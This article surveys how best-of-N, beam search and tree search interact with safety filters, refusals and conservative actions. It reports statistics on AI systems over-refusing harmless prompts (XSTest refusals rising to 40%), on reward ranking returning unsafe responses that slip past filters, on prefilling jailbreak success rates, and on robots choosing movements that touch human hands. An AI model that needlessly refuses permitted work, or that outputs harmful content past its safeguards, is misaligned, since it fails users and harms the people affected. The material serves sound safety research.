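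In one of their examples, a user wants to cause an economic panic with a cyberattack. Beam search with a weighted sum returned a response that said manipulating the market with a cyberattack was impossible, then recommended spreading false information on social media. InferenceGuard refused. In this hand-picked case, a hard limit protected a warranted refusal better than a penalty did.

"Almost surely safe" means that an ideal version of the method is mathematically guaranteed to stay within budget, as measured by the cost model. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so if it rated a harmful response as safe, the search could return that response and the evaluation would count it as a success.

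### How ranking can undo a filter

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study what happens when the safety scorer makes such mistakes. Their system samples N responses, filters them with a safety model and returns the accepted response with the highest reward. If the filter accepts nothing, the system abstains. They define safety hacking as returning a response that passes the filter but is unsafe.

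For the system to return an unsafe response, the filter must wrongly accept it and the reward model must wrongly rank it above every safe response that also passed. A larger pool makes the filter more likely to accept at least one unsafe response. Whether it also makes the reward model more likely to rank an unsafe response first depends on the upper tails of the reward scores for the safe and unsafe responses that pass.

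For a single sample and a score t, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that the response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe response that passes. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking approaches 1 if some sequence of scores $t_N$ satisfies

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$$

Each product is the expected number of candidates scoring above $t_N$ in a pool of N. The condition holds if $t_N$ can rise as the pool grows so that safe candidates almost never exceed it while more and more unsafe ones do. The highest-scoring candidate is then almost certainly unsafe.

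For a finite pool, the chance of safety hacking is at least

$$(1-\Psi_A(t))^N - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N$$

for any t, because this is the probability that no safe candidate scores above t and at least one unsafe one does. If 1% of samples are accepted unsafe responses that outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

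Even with a safety filter that is accurate on average, best-of-N selection can return an unsafe response. Wachi and colleagues give an example with two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe, in which the filter accepts the unsafe one. Making the unsafe response rarer lowers the average errors of both scorers, which can be made arbitrarily small. But if the unsafe response appears on average once in 1,000 samples and scores slightly higher than the safe one, drawing about 3,000 samples gives a 95% chance of returning it.

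Refusals may be especially vulnerable. On a harmful prompt, most of the safe responses that pass the filter could be refusals, and if refusals read alike, their scores probably have a short upper tail. A few fluent, high-scoring unsafe responses would then be enough to satisfy the condition. This is an inference, because the theorem covers all safe responses, not refusals specifically.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulation. Of all samples, 39% are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. Safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Among the responses the system returned, the unsafe share rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

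Those pools are very large, and with the same inputs the unsafe share is only about 3% at N = 16 and about 30% at N = 256. When the reward model's errors were equally large for both groups, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32, so drawing more samples isn't dangerous in itself.

### The same candidates under two reward models

The main experiment used 714 harmful prompts from public tests of model safety. For each prompt, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and a response passed only if it was rated safe with at least 95% confidence. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety test, determined which responses counted as unsafe. That classifier can also be wrong, so the reported rates of unsafe responses could differ from human judgments.

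The Beaver reward model from *Safe RLHF* ranked the accepted responses, and in a separate run a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family ranked them instead. With a single candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the returned responses were unsafe. Choosing among all 256 candidates raised that share to 13.4% with Beaver and lowered it to 6.8% with Skywork.

An unsafe response can be selected either because no safe candidate is left after filtering or because it outranks the remaining safe ones. The table splits the totals between these two cases, with small differences due to rounding.

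| Reason an unsafe response won | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe candidate left | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe outranked safe | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The first row depends only on which candidates passed the filter, not on the reward model. It falls as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to include at least one safe response. Both reward models ranked the same candidates, with the same filter decisions and safety labels, so the whole difference between them at N = 256 comes from their rankings.

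The score distributions show the same pattern. Unsafe accepted responses were over-represented among the highest Beaver scores, while safe accepted responses extended further into the upper tail of Skywork's scores. Beaver's training probably explains part of this difference. Its developers trained it on helpfulness and used the cost model to measure harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the underlying dataset, reports that the helpfulness reward isn't significantly correlated with whether a response is safe. A developer who combines such a reward model with a filter therefore relies on the filter alone for safety.

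Skywork's result is encouraging for warranted caution, but it doesn't measure how many refusals survive. A response counted as safe if the HarmBench classifier didn't label it harmful, so redirections and failed attempts to comply could count too. Skywork might have kept more refusals than Beaver, or it might have replaced refusals with harmless answers. The experiment also doesn't suggest that Skywork models favour caution in general, since models from the same family nearly always scored a hedged wrong answer below the same answer stated plainly.

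Wachi and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade the responses on a scale that gives 0 to both unsafe and useless ones. When Beaver ranked the responses, this grade fell as N grew, even though the reward used for ranking kept rising. They got a similar but weaker result when they replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a smaller filter from Google. With Beaver ranking the responses, the share of unsafe responses rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.

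### Staying close to what the filter accepts

To limit the damage, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which draws at random from the accepted candidates and favours higher scores only moderately. If M candidates pass, it returns candidate i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{M}\max\left(0,\ \frac{s_i - m}{\beta}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the reward score, cut off at a fixed minimum and maximum, and the system chooses m so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three accepted candidates score 3, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the rule returns them with probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%. With β = 0.1 it always returns the first, as plain ranking does, and with β = 10 the probabilities are nearly equal.

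Let κ be the unsafe share of the responses that the filter accepts, and let S be the difference between the maximum and minimum scores. The chance of returning an unsafe response then satisfies

$$|\Pr(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa| \le \sqrt{\frac{S}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

The limit doesn't depend on N, so a larger pool can't push the unsafe share towards 1 as it does with plain ranking. However, the limit can be loose. In the simulation, where κ is 0.025, S is 4 and β is 1, it allows an unsafe share of up to 34%, but the measured share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size.

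In the language-model experiment, the rule kept the unsafe share closer to its starting value than plain ranking did when Beaver supplied the scores. With Skywork at N = 256, the rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. This can happen because the formula limits movement away from κ in both directions, including when a reward model is shifting selection towards safe responses.

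The proof applies to any group of accepted responses, including refusals. If refusals make up 80% of what the filter accepts and S/β is 1, the rule returns a refusal at least 40% of the time when at least one response passes the filter, however poorly the reward model scores refusals. The same lower bound would apply to unwarranted refusals of harmless prompts.

### Refusing only when nothing passes

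Many filtered systems have a fallback for when the filter rejects every candidate. If the fallback is a stock refusal, a larger pool makes the system refuse less often, even if the reward model has no bias against refusals.

Suppose that the sampled responses to some prompt include no refusals and that 5% of them pass the filter. The system refuses only if all N fail, which happens with probability $0.95^N$:

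| Candidates | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 3.8% |

If the prompt is harmless and the filter is too strict, extra candidates make it more likely that a good answer passes. If the prompt is harmful and the 5% of candidates that pass are all filter mistakes, the system returns an unsafe response 96% of the time at N = 64. The reward model can't prevent this, because every candidate it ranks is unsafe.

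The ShieldGemma experiment measured how often the system fell back to abstaining, which dropped from 14.2% of prompts at N = 1 to 1.3% at N = 256. The published unsafe shares exclude abstentions, so they understate the change for users. Across all prompts, unsafe responses rose from roughly 10% to 15%. Some of the lost abstentions must have become safe responses, so not all of that loss was harmful.

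A developer can make the filter stricter as N grows, as Rho and Lee did with their minimum score, or require several candidates to pass. In the example, a system that refuses unless at least 4 of 16 candidates pass will refuse more than 99% of the time. This requirement hardly affects prompts for which most responses pass.

When a safety filter rejects every candidate, the system can still return one of them instead of refusing. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a method that tests up to K possible next tokens for safety at each step of generation. If all of them fail, it continues with the one that has the highest estimated chance of leading to a safe response. The best-of-N equivalent would return the least unsafe candidate, which could be harmful even if the filter had correctly rejected the whole pool.

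*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) instead adds a safe default response, usually a refusal, to every pool. It measures each candidate's helpfulness and risk relative to that default, then assigns the candidates probabilities that maximise expected helpfulness while capping the total extra risk. Because the cap applies to the whole mixture, the system can sometimes return a slightly risky answer and otherwise a safer one. With risk scores from Llama Guard 3, this method recovered 81 more responses that people judged safe than the best simple cutoff did.

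Adding a refusal to every pool makes one available even when the model never writes it. But the refusal loses to any more helpful answer that the risk cap allows, so the system refuses mainly when the risk scores rule out the alternatives. A harmful answer with a mistakenly low risk score can still displace the refusal.

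## Beam search and tree search: pruning before the response is finished

Beam search and tree search discard partial responses, so they can remove a response before the model writes the warning, correction or admission of ignorance it would have ended with.

### Step-level beam search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a version of beam search that prunes after each step of a response, such as a line of a worked solution. The model writes K candidate first steps, and the search keeps the b highest-scoring ones. The model then extends each of those in K/b ways, giving K candidates for the next round.

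With K = 64 and b = 8, for example, the search deletes 56 partial responses each round. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a search that kept 4 partial responses and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways.

The earlier question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets shows how this differs from best-of-N. Here K = 4 and b = 2, and the scores are made up.

| Opening | Score of the opening | Score of the complete response |
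|---|---|---|
| "Yes, ibuprofen works well for aches and pains." | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| "Most people can take it for a day or two." | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "That depends on which tablets you take." | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure about this one." | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The third response goes on to explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist. Best-of-4 returns this response because the warning raises its score. Beam search removes it after the first round, before the model has written the warning, because the opening alone looks unhelpful.

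The effect on abstentions probably depends on what the partial score estimates. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach a correct answer. If its training labels count "I don't know" as a failure, an accurate model should give a path a low score once it is clearly heading for an abstention, and the better the model predicts outcomes, the earlier the search would remove abstentions. A process reward model rates the steps written so far. Since "the problem doesn't give the height" can be a correct step, this model might keep the same path in the search until the final choice. Both predictions are based on how developers train these scorers, and no published experiment seems to have tracked abstentions through a search.

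Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of corrections more directly in *Beyond the First Error*. They gave three open process reward models solutions that all reached the right answer, some free of errors and others containing a mistake that was later fixed. The best model recognised 98% of the error-free solutions as correct but 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two, the rate fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

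Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data whose labels stop at the first mistake or mark every later step as wrong. They relabelled the data so that a step counts as correct if it repairs an error or starts a sound new approach. The resulting reward model chose better solutions than other reward models did, both when selecting from 64 complete candidates and when picking one of eight candidates at each step. The original test used complete solutions, so it doesn't show how many corrections a search would remove. But a partial solution that contains a mistake looks worst just before the correction, so a search that compares candidates at that point could discard it.

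### Survival over many rounds

Even a mild disadvantage compounds over repeated rounds of pruning. If a cautious path has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 35% chance of surviving 10 rounds, 12% of surviving 20, and 4% of surviving 30. It would need a 96.6% chance in each round to have an even chance of surviving 20. Searches of 10 to 30 rounds are realistic for worked solutions, since Yu, Li and Wang allowed up to 10 steps for grade-school problems and 30 for competition problems.

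The calculation assumes that every round is equally risky and independent of the others. In practice, a path that has scored well for five rounds will probably score well in the sixth, so most of the losses may come early.

Early pruning is biased against caution only if the openings that lead to it score lower. If the first few steps don't indicate whether a response will end in a warning, pruning removes paths with and without warnings at the same rate. It can still do some harm by making the final candidates more alike. Suppose a fifth of openings always lead to a warning and the rest never do. Four independent samples include at least one warning 59% of the time. If all four finalists in a beam search descend from one opening, chosen without regard to caution, they include a warning only 20% of the time. The average share of warnings is the same in both cases, but after the beam search,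 a final scorer that scores warnings highly is much less likely to have one to select.

### Losing correct solutions

The best measurements of pruning come from mathematics, where researchers can check whether a deleted path could have reached the right answer. The scores used for pruning are less reliable early in a solution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that a process reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

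Across 23 sets of maths problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, two versions of beam search about 72%, and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences weren't statistically significant, although the searches used much more computation. The version of Monte Carlo tree search tested completes a response from each new branch and scores only the ending. If the scorer values caution, a warning or correction could then count towards a branch's score before the search abandons that branch.

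Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently without pruning any. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. With one solution per problem, beam search did better. With an outcome value model on competition problems from the MATH benchmark, repeated sampling overtook it at 4 solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. With a process reward model on grade-school problems, repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions.

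The loss grew with difficulty. The table shows search coverage minus repeated-sampling coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath guided by an outcome value model.

| MATH problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Coverage somewhat overstates the performance of repeated sampling, because a system that returns one response still has to find the right one among the 32. But it isolates the loss caused by pruning. Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution from the failed searches several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search deleted all the remaining paths that could still succeed in a single round. This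 happened most often when such paths were rare.

These figures are about correct paths, and extending them to cautious ones is an inference. It seems reasonable, because the scorers in these experiments had learned to score correct solutions higher and still deleted many of them. There is no reason to expect a scorer that ignores or penalises caution to do better at keeping a rare path that leads to a warning, though one trained to recognise warranted caution might.

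Yu, Li and Wang also tried two repairs. The first, using soft selection in every round, increased how often the search kept at least one workable path, by 1.6 to 11.8 points. The second, completing each partial solution once and scoring the result, helped by up to 6.0 points when the search ignored the partial solution's own score. The second repair could be useful for preserving caution because the scorer rates the ending as well as the opening. Backtracking is another option, since it lets the search return to an earlier point and recover deleted paths. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes a backtracking method designed to preserve the variety of the original model's responses, which might also help to preserve cautious ones.

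### How scoring errors become selection bias

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain why a scorer's errors don't cancel out over many rounds. The optimizer's curse applies in every round, so even errors that average zero become a bias among the surviving candidates.

In their model, a score is the true value of a partial response plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise. Suppose V of the candidates can still reach a correct answer and D can't, and the first group's advantage, before noise, is at most γ standard deviations of the noise. If the search keeps only the top candidate, the chance that it keeps a dead end is at least

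$$\Phi(a)^{V}\left[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{D}\right]$$

for any number a, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The first factor is the chance that no good path gets an error above a. The second is the chance that at least one dead end gets an error large enough to overcome its disadvantage.

With one good path and γ = 2, the search goes wrong at least 19% of the time when there are 15 dead ends and at least 38% of the time when there are 63. Extra candidates help when enough of them are good, but when a kind of path is rare, they may mostly add competitors to it. Keeping b candidates instead of one makes failure less likely, since at least b dead ends must then outrank every good path, but the risk still accumulates from round to round.

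To reduce it, Joo and Klabjan keep partial responses that score well and differ from one another. If the scorer overrates one response, it probably overrates near-copies too, so filling the beam with them bets everything on one possible error. Their search chooses the group of survivors with the highest value of

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over the group, $s_i$ is a score, and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two responses (1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are very different). B reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. Suppose two near-identical openings score 0.90 and 0.88, a very different one scores 0.80, and the search can keep two. With B = 0.5, the near-copies are worth 1.78 − 1.00 = 0.78 together, while the first and third are worth 1.70 − 0.71 = 0.99. Ordinary beam search keeps the near-copies, and this rule keeps the different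 one.

The rule was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons, and improved on ordinary beam search guided by the same reward model by an average of 17% to 35%. Much of that average improvement comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

No one has tested this method on cautious responses, but it should preserve them better than the similarity rule of Jinnai and colleagues, which protects caution only where it is common. With this method, a single cautious opening among confident ones gets a higher score for being different, though the finished response would still have to be chosen in the final selection.

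### Refusals show themselves early

Howard and colleagues found that refusals can usually be recognized from their first few words, which distinguishes them from warnings and corrections. An early score can therefore remove refusals immediately or commit the system to refusing.

Suppose half of a model's openings are refusals, and the search samples K = 16 openings and keeps the b = 4 with the highest scores. If the scorer always rates refusals slightly above other openings, all four survivors are refusals whenever the 16 include at least four, which happens 98.9% of the time. If it always rates refusals slightly below other openings, the search removes every refusal 98.9% of the time. Later rounds can't reverse either result unless the model changes course partway through a response.

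Beam search scores partial answers, whereas Best-of-N, which can be just as one-sided, scores complete ones. After one step of beam search, an answer to a harmful request may consist only of "Sure, here's an overview", which contains nothing dangerous. A safety scorer is then unlikely to rate the refusal much higher, but a helpfulness scorer may already rate it low enough for the search to discard it.

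One way round this is to teach the scorer where an opening tends to lead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, trained models to reason about a request's risks step by step and refuse only at the end, if at all. That would seem to expose the refusal to every round of pruning. But they trained their process reward model on search trees in which the value of each step came from the responses that eventually followed it. Each final response earned

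$$R = S\,H + 2S$$

where H is helpfulness and S is safety, both from −1 to 1. Detailed harmful instructions with H = 0.9 and S = −0.8 earn −2.32, while a refusal with H = −0.5 and S = 0.9 earns 1.35. Any safe response outranks any unsafe one, and being helpful makes an unsafe response worse.

On StrongReject, a test of resistance to attacks, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.88 out of 1, and 0.94 when the reward model was used to guide the choice of responses. So scoring partial responses doesn't have to work against caution that comes late, as long as the scorer was trained on complete responses in which refusing was the right ending.

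### Search with a safety scorer

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with beam search and tree search in *SAFFRON-1* as defences against the prefilling attack, which forces a response to begin as if the model had already agreed, for example with "Step 1:". Llama 3 8B then wrote up to 32 more tokens, and a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored the candidates. Because the attack fixes the opening, any refusal has to come later.

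With about 90 TFLOP of computation (90 trillion arithmetic operations), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the computation used for scoring rather than to the pruning of refusals. Best-of-N scores each complete response once, whereas the searches score every extension they consider, which uses much of their available computation. They add that searches on maths problems can also take a majority vote among final answers, which isn't possible with open-ended safety prompts.

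A follow-up test fits the first explanation. When beam search considered four extensions of each partial response instead of two, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. The scorer's difficulty with harmless-looking beginnings may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

To reduce computation, they built a scorer that rates every possible next token in one call. They took about 4 million partial responses from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, scored them with Llama Guard, and trained the scorer to predict Llama Guard's score from the text and the token that came next. Scores for tokens that never appeared in that data are unreliable, so the search excludes those tokens. It also stores and reuses the computation for beginnings that candidate responses share.

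The next table gives attack success for each method with the same computing budget, on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Every method did better than no defence. On HEx-PHI, the share of responses that resisted the attack rose from 10.3% to 24.2% with ordinary beam search and to 59.1% with SAFFRON-1. If the undefended rate represents a random sample, safe responses had survival ratios of about 2.3 and 5.7, compared with 4.1 for best-of-N. Pruning with a safety scorer therefore raised the share of safe responses, including in SAFFRON-1, which pruned at every token. Safe responses include redirections as well as refusals. The tests contained no harmless prompts, so the rate of unwarranted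 refusals is unknown.

Best-of-N is not always safer than pruning partial responses. Ji and colleagues' InferenceGuard, which prunes them, kept more responses within its safety budget than best-of-N did with the same hard limit.

### Adding refusals in the first few tokens

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used early refusals in AlignBeam, a method for models that have lost much of their caution through specialised training or never had it. A small safety-trained model, the anchor, helps the main model write the first few tokens, usually six. At each position, the method blends the two models' probabilities for the next token, converting tokens to text and back because the models may split text into tokens differently. It produces three openings this way, and the main model finishes each one alone. A judge then rates how harmful each response is and picks the safest.

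On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate of five models rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. Most of the increase came within the first few tokens. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, trying several openings without further blending raised refusals from 17.5% to 30.4%, and blending three more tokens raised them to 92.7%.

An early commitment to refuse also leads to more refusals of harmless prompts. For the same Llama model, refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Some of these may not be real refusals, because the count includes any response containing words such as "sorry", "illegal" or "harmful", even a helpful answer that mentions what is illegal. Still, such a large increase suggests that much of the added caution was unwarranted.

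The extra refusals seem to come mainly from the anchor. When Chawla and colleagues developed only one opening, leaving the judge nothing to choose from, refusals of harmful requests stayed the same or rose slightly, while refusals on XSTest rose by a further 6.4 points. Choosing among three responses therefore made the system a little less likely to refuse harmless prompts, perhaps because a judge of harm rates both a harmless answer and a refusal as safe and so has no reason to favor the refusal.

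Another of their tests suggests the opposite. The method still produced a substantial number of refusals with an anchor that had no safety training, and they attribute roughly half of the total gain to beam search. It is hard to tell how much of that gain is due to the search, since models without safety training can refuse too. One of the five main models, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 91.9% of AdvBench prompts before any intervention.

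The first words of a response don't always determine whether the model refuses. With six blended tokens, a maths model began by refusing but then answered the harmful request, so Chawla and colleagues extended the blending to 20 tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, average refusals rose by only 1.5 points.

### Pruning by score gap instead of rank

Averaging several scores for each candidate doesn't always make pruning safer. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, tested this on a route-planning task in which a language model rated possible next stops on a tour of 50 cities. When the best next city wasn't the nearest one, keeping only the top four candidates removed the best city 57.5% of the time with one score per candidate and 64.4% of the time with an average of 16. Averaging removes random noise, but the model consistently underrated those cities. Averaging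 likewise wouldn't correct a scorer that consistently underrates cautious openings.

In their analysis, if a scorer's consistent error can be as large as L in either direction, repeated scoring can guarantee a safe deletion only when the candidate's true value is more than 4L below the best. With L = 5 on a 100-point scale, averaging more scores can never guarantee that it is safe to delete a candidate within 20 points of the best.

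PAC-CF therefore deletes candidates that fall too far behind the leader, however many that leaves, and uses past searches to decide how far is too far:

1. Run the original search on tasks with checkable solutions, recording all candidates and scores.
2. Afterwards, find the candidates that led to an accepted solution.
3. Wherever there was at least one, measure how far the best of them scored below the leader, and note the largest such gap in each task.
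4. Set the threshold τ so that it covers the required share of tasks. For 95% coverage with 99 tasks, τ is the 95th smallest gap.
5. In new searches, delete only candidates that score more than τ below the leader.

In one of their examples, the task is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three possible first moves score 82, 80 and 76, and only the one scoring 76 can lead to a solution. Keeping the top two moves discards it, whereas keeping every move within a set distance of the top score retains it if that distance is at least 6 points.

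If new tasks resemble those used for calibration, at least one workable path survives every round of the original search with 95% probability. The guarantee applies only to tasks where the original search finds a workable path, and it doesn't strictly cover the search with pruning, because pruning changes which candidates come up later. In practice, at least one workable path survived in 97.5% of number puzzles and 99.8% of block-stacking tasks. Across three types of task and five search methods, PAC-CF cut the number of model calls by 6% to 9%, with slightly better results under small budgets and no clear difference under large ones. A developer has to recalibrate after changing the scorer, the search method or the type of task.

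The same procedure could protect warranted caution if, in step 2, the developer gave the candidates that led to it their own label, separate from the one for correct answers. The guarantee is only that the search keeps at least one acceptable path, so if a confident answer and a well-founded warning both count as acceptable, the search can keep the answer and drop the warning.

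## Conservative actions in agents and robots

A person can reject a bad answer after reading it, but when the candidates are actions, the system carries out the selected one, and the result may be hard to undo. An agent that selects the wrong action can delete a folder, place an order or push a robot arm into someone's hand.

Scorers for agents usually measure progress on the task. Stopping or asking makes no progress, and a slow, safe route makes less than a fast, risky one, so conservative actions tend to score lower even when the scorer is accurate. Abstentions have the same problem when a checker rewards only correct answers, but a wrong action can do far more harm than a wrong answer. Suppose the delay from asking the user is a loss of 1 point, and deleting a folder they needed is a loss of 1,000. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of deleting a needed folder is above 0.1%.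 A scorer that leaves out the loss from deletion will never favour asking. One that includes it has to distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% risk, which is a lot to expect when a good verifier ranks a successful run above a failed one only about 78% of the time.

An agent may also make many selections in one task. If each of 40 selections has a 0.5% chance of picking something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful pick is 18%.

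### A robot with a flawed simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how selection affects a robot's safety. The experiment used a policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. It was tested on 60 cases from a simulated benchmark called LIBERO-Safety, covering 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty. The robot must complete tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without gripping objects wrongly or touching obstacles or simulated human hands. It attempted each case ten times.

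In each attempt, the robot repeats the same cycle up to 40 times:

1. The policy proposes N short movements, each lasting five control steps. N ranged from 1 to 75.
2. A physics simulator predicts the result of each movement.
3. The verifier gives each prediction a safety score and a task score and averages the two.
4. The robot carries out the movement with the highest average.

Because the robot's world was a simulation, Khattar and colleagues could give the verifier either an exact copy of it or one of three copies with deliberate errors, which affected only the scores. One flawed copy got the objects' positions wrong, typically by about 10 cm in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

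The table shows the results over all 60 cases. Safe completion means that the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

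Selection with a perfect verifier more than halved the rate of violations. With the three flawed verifiers taken together, the rate fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, which could be due to chance. On average, the verifiers' errors removed most of the safety benefit but did not make the robot more dangerous than it was without selection.

In some groups of tasks, extra candidates made the robot arm more dangerous. On the hardest human-interaction tasks, when the arm was simulated as too strong, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised violations from 10% to 18% and cut safe completion from 82% to 70%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, and the violation rates come from only 5 and 9 attempts out of 50. But violations still rose, from 13% to 20%, when they increased the number of attempts per case from 10 to 18.

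In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 4 in 10 attempts with 5 candidates to 8 in 10 with 50, yet the robot completed the task every time. A developer tracking only task completion would have missed the problem. Verifier errors don't always lead to recklessness, though. When the robot had to hand over a soda can, going from 5 to 75 candidates cut completion from 50% to 10% but caused no violations.

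### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

The robot can select an unsafe movement for two reasons. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation but still ranks the movement first, because the movement gains more points for progress on the task than it loses for the violation. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier wrongly predicts that the movement will be safe.

A worked example shows the difference. If the verifier predicts v violations over the five steps and gives the movement a task score of T, the total is

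$$R = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,T, \qquad S = -\min(v/5,\ 1)$$

When the robot is holding an object, carrying it 10 cm closer to its target adds 0.4 to T, and shorter distances add proportionally less. Suppose the robot is carrying a mug and a person's hand is in the way. The three movements are made up, but the scores follow the formulas in the paper.

| Movement | Distance gained | Predicted violations | S | T | R |
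|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, brushing the hand | 8 cm | 1 | −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Around the hand | 2 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Stay still | 0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot brushes the hand even though the verifier predicted the contact. With equal weights, one violation lowers the score by as much as 5 cm of progress raises it, and going straight gains 6 cm more than going around. If safety had more than 1.2 times the weight of the task, the robot would go around. (The paper's text describes each violation as scoring −1, which would also make the robot go around, but its formula gives −0.2.) The robot would stay still only if the policy had proposed staying still and every other option had a negative total score.

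If the simulator puts the hand a few centimetres from its real position and predicts no contact, going straight has a safety score of 0 and a total of 0.16. It wins no matter how heavily the developer weights safety.

In the accepted choice, the verifier predicted the risk, but the scoring rule gave more weight to 6 cm of progress than to avoiding it. A developer who disagrees with that trade-off can change the weights. Changing the weights would not fix the missed choice, because the verifier had no evidence that going around was safer.

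The perfect verifier detects every violation within the five steps it simulates, so its remaining 4.5% must come from accepted choices or from moments when every candidate broke a rule.

### Three attempts to make the robot safer

The first remedy, safety-first selection, rules out accepted choices. It discards every movement with a predicted violation, picks the movement with the best task score among the rest, and selects no action if none remain. Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the verifier with wrong object positions. The number of decisions at which it picked an unsafe movement, all of them missed choices, rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. As with the safety filters for language models, a larger pool contained more candidates that wrongly passed the check.

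The rule also chose to do nothing less often as the pool grew. It selected no action at 268 decisions with 5 candidates, 68 with 10, 3 with 30, and 0 with 50 or more. These counts are the experiment's closest measure of whether conservative actions survive selection, but they don't show whether the lost stops were warranted, because Khattar and colleagues didn't test whether stopping would have been safe. Some stops were probably needless, since a larger pool may have contained a safe movement. Others may have been replaced by some of the 66 additional unsafe choices.

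Safety-first selection also wouldn't have prevented the missed choices that ordinary selection made with the other two verifiers. These rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong arm as the pool grew from 5 to 75. If a movement with no predicted violation wins under the weighted score, it already has the best task score among the movements that look safe, so the safety-first rule would pick it too.

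The second remedy was soft selection, a random draw weighted towards higher scores. The third kept soft selection but recalibrated the weights on safety and task progress, fitting them separately for each kind of verifier error. In the table, the baseline for the soft-selection columns is ordinary best-of-75, and the baseline for the new-weights columns is soft selection with equal weights.

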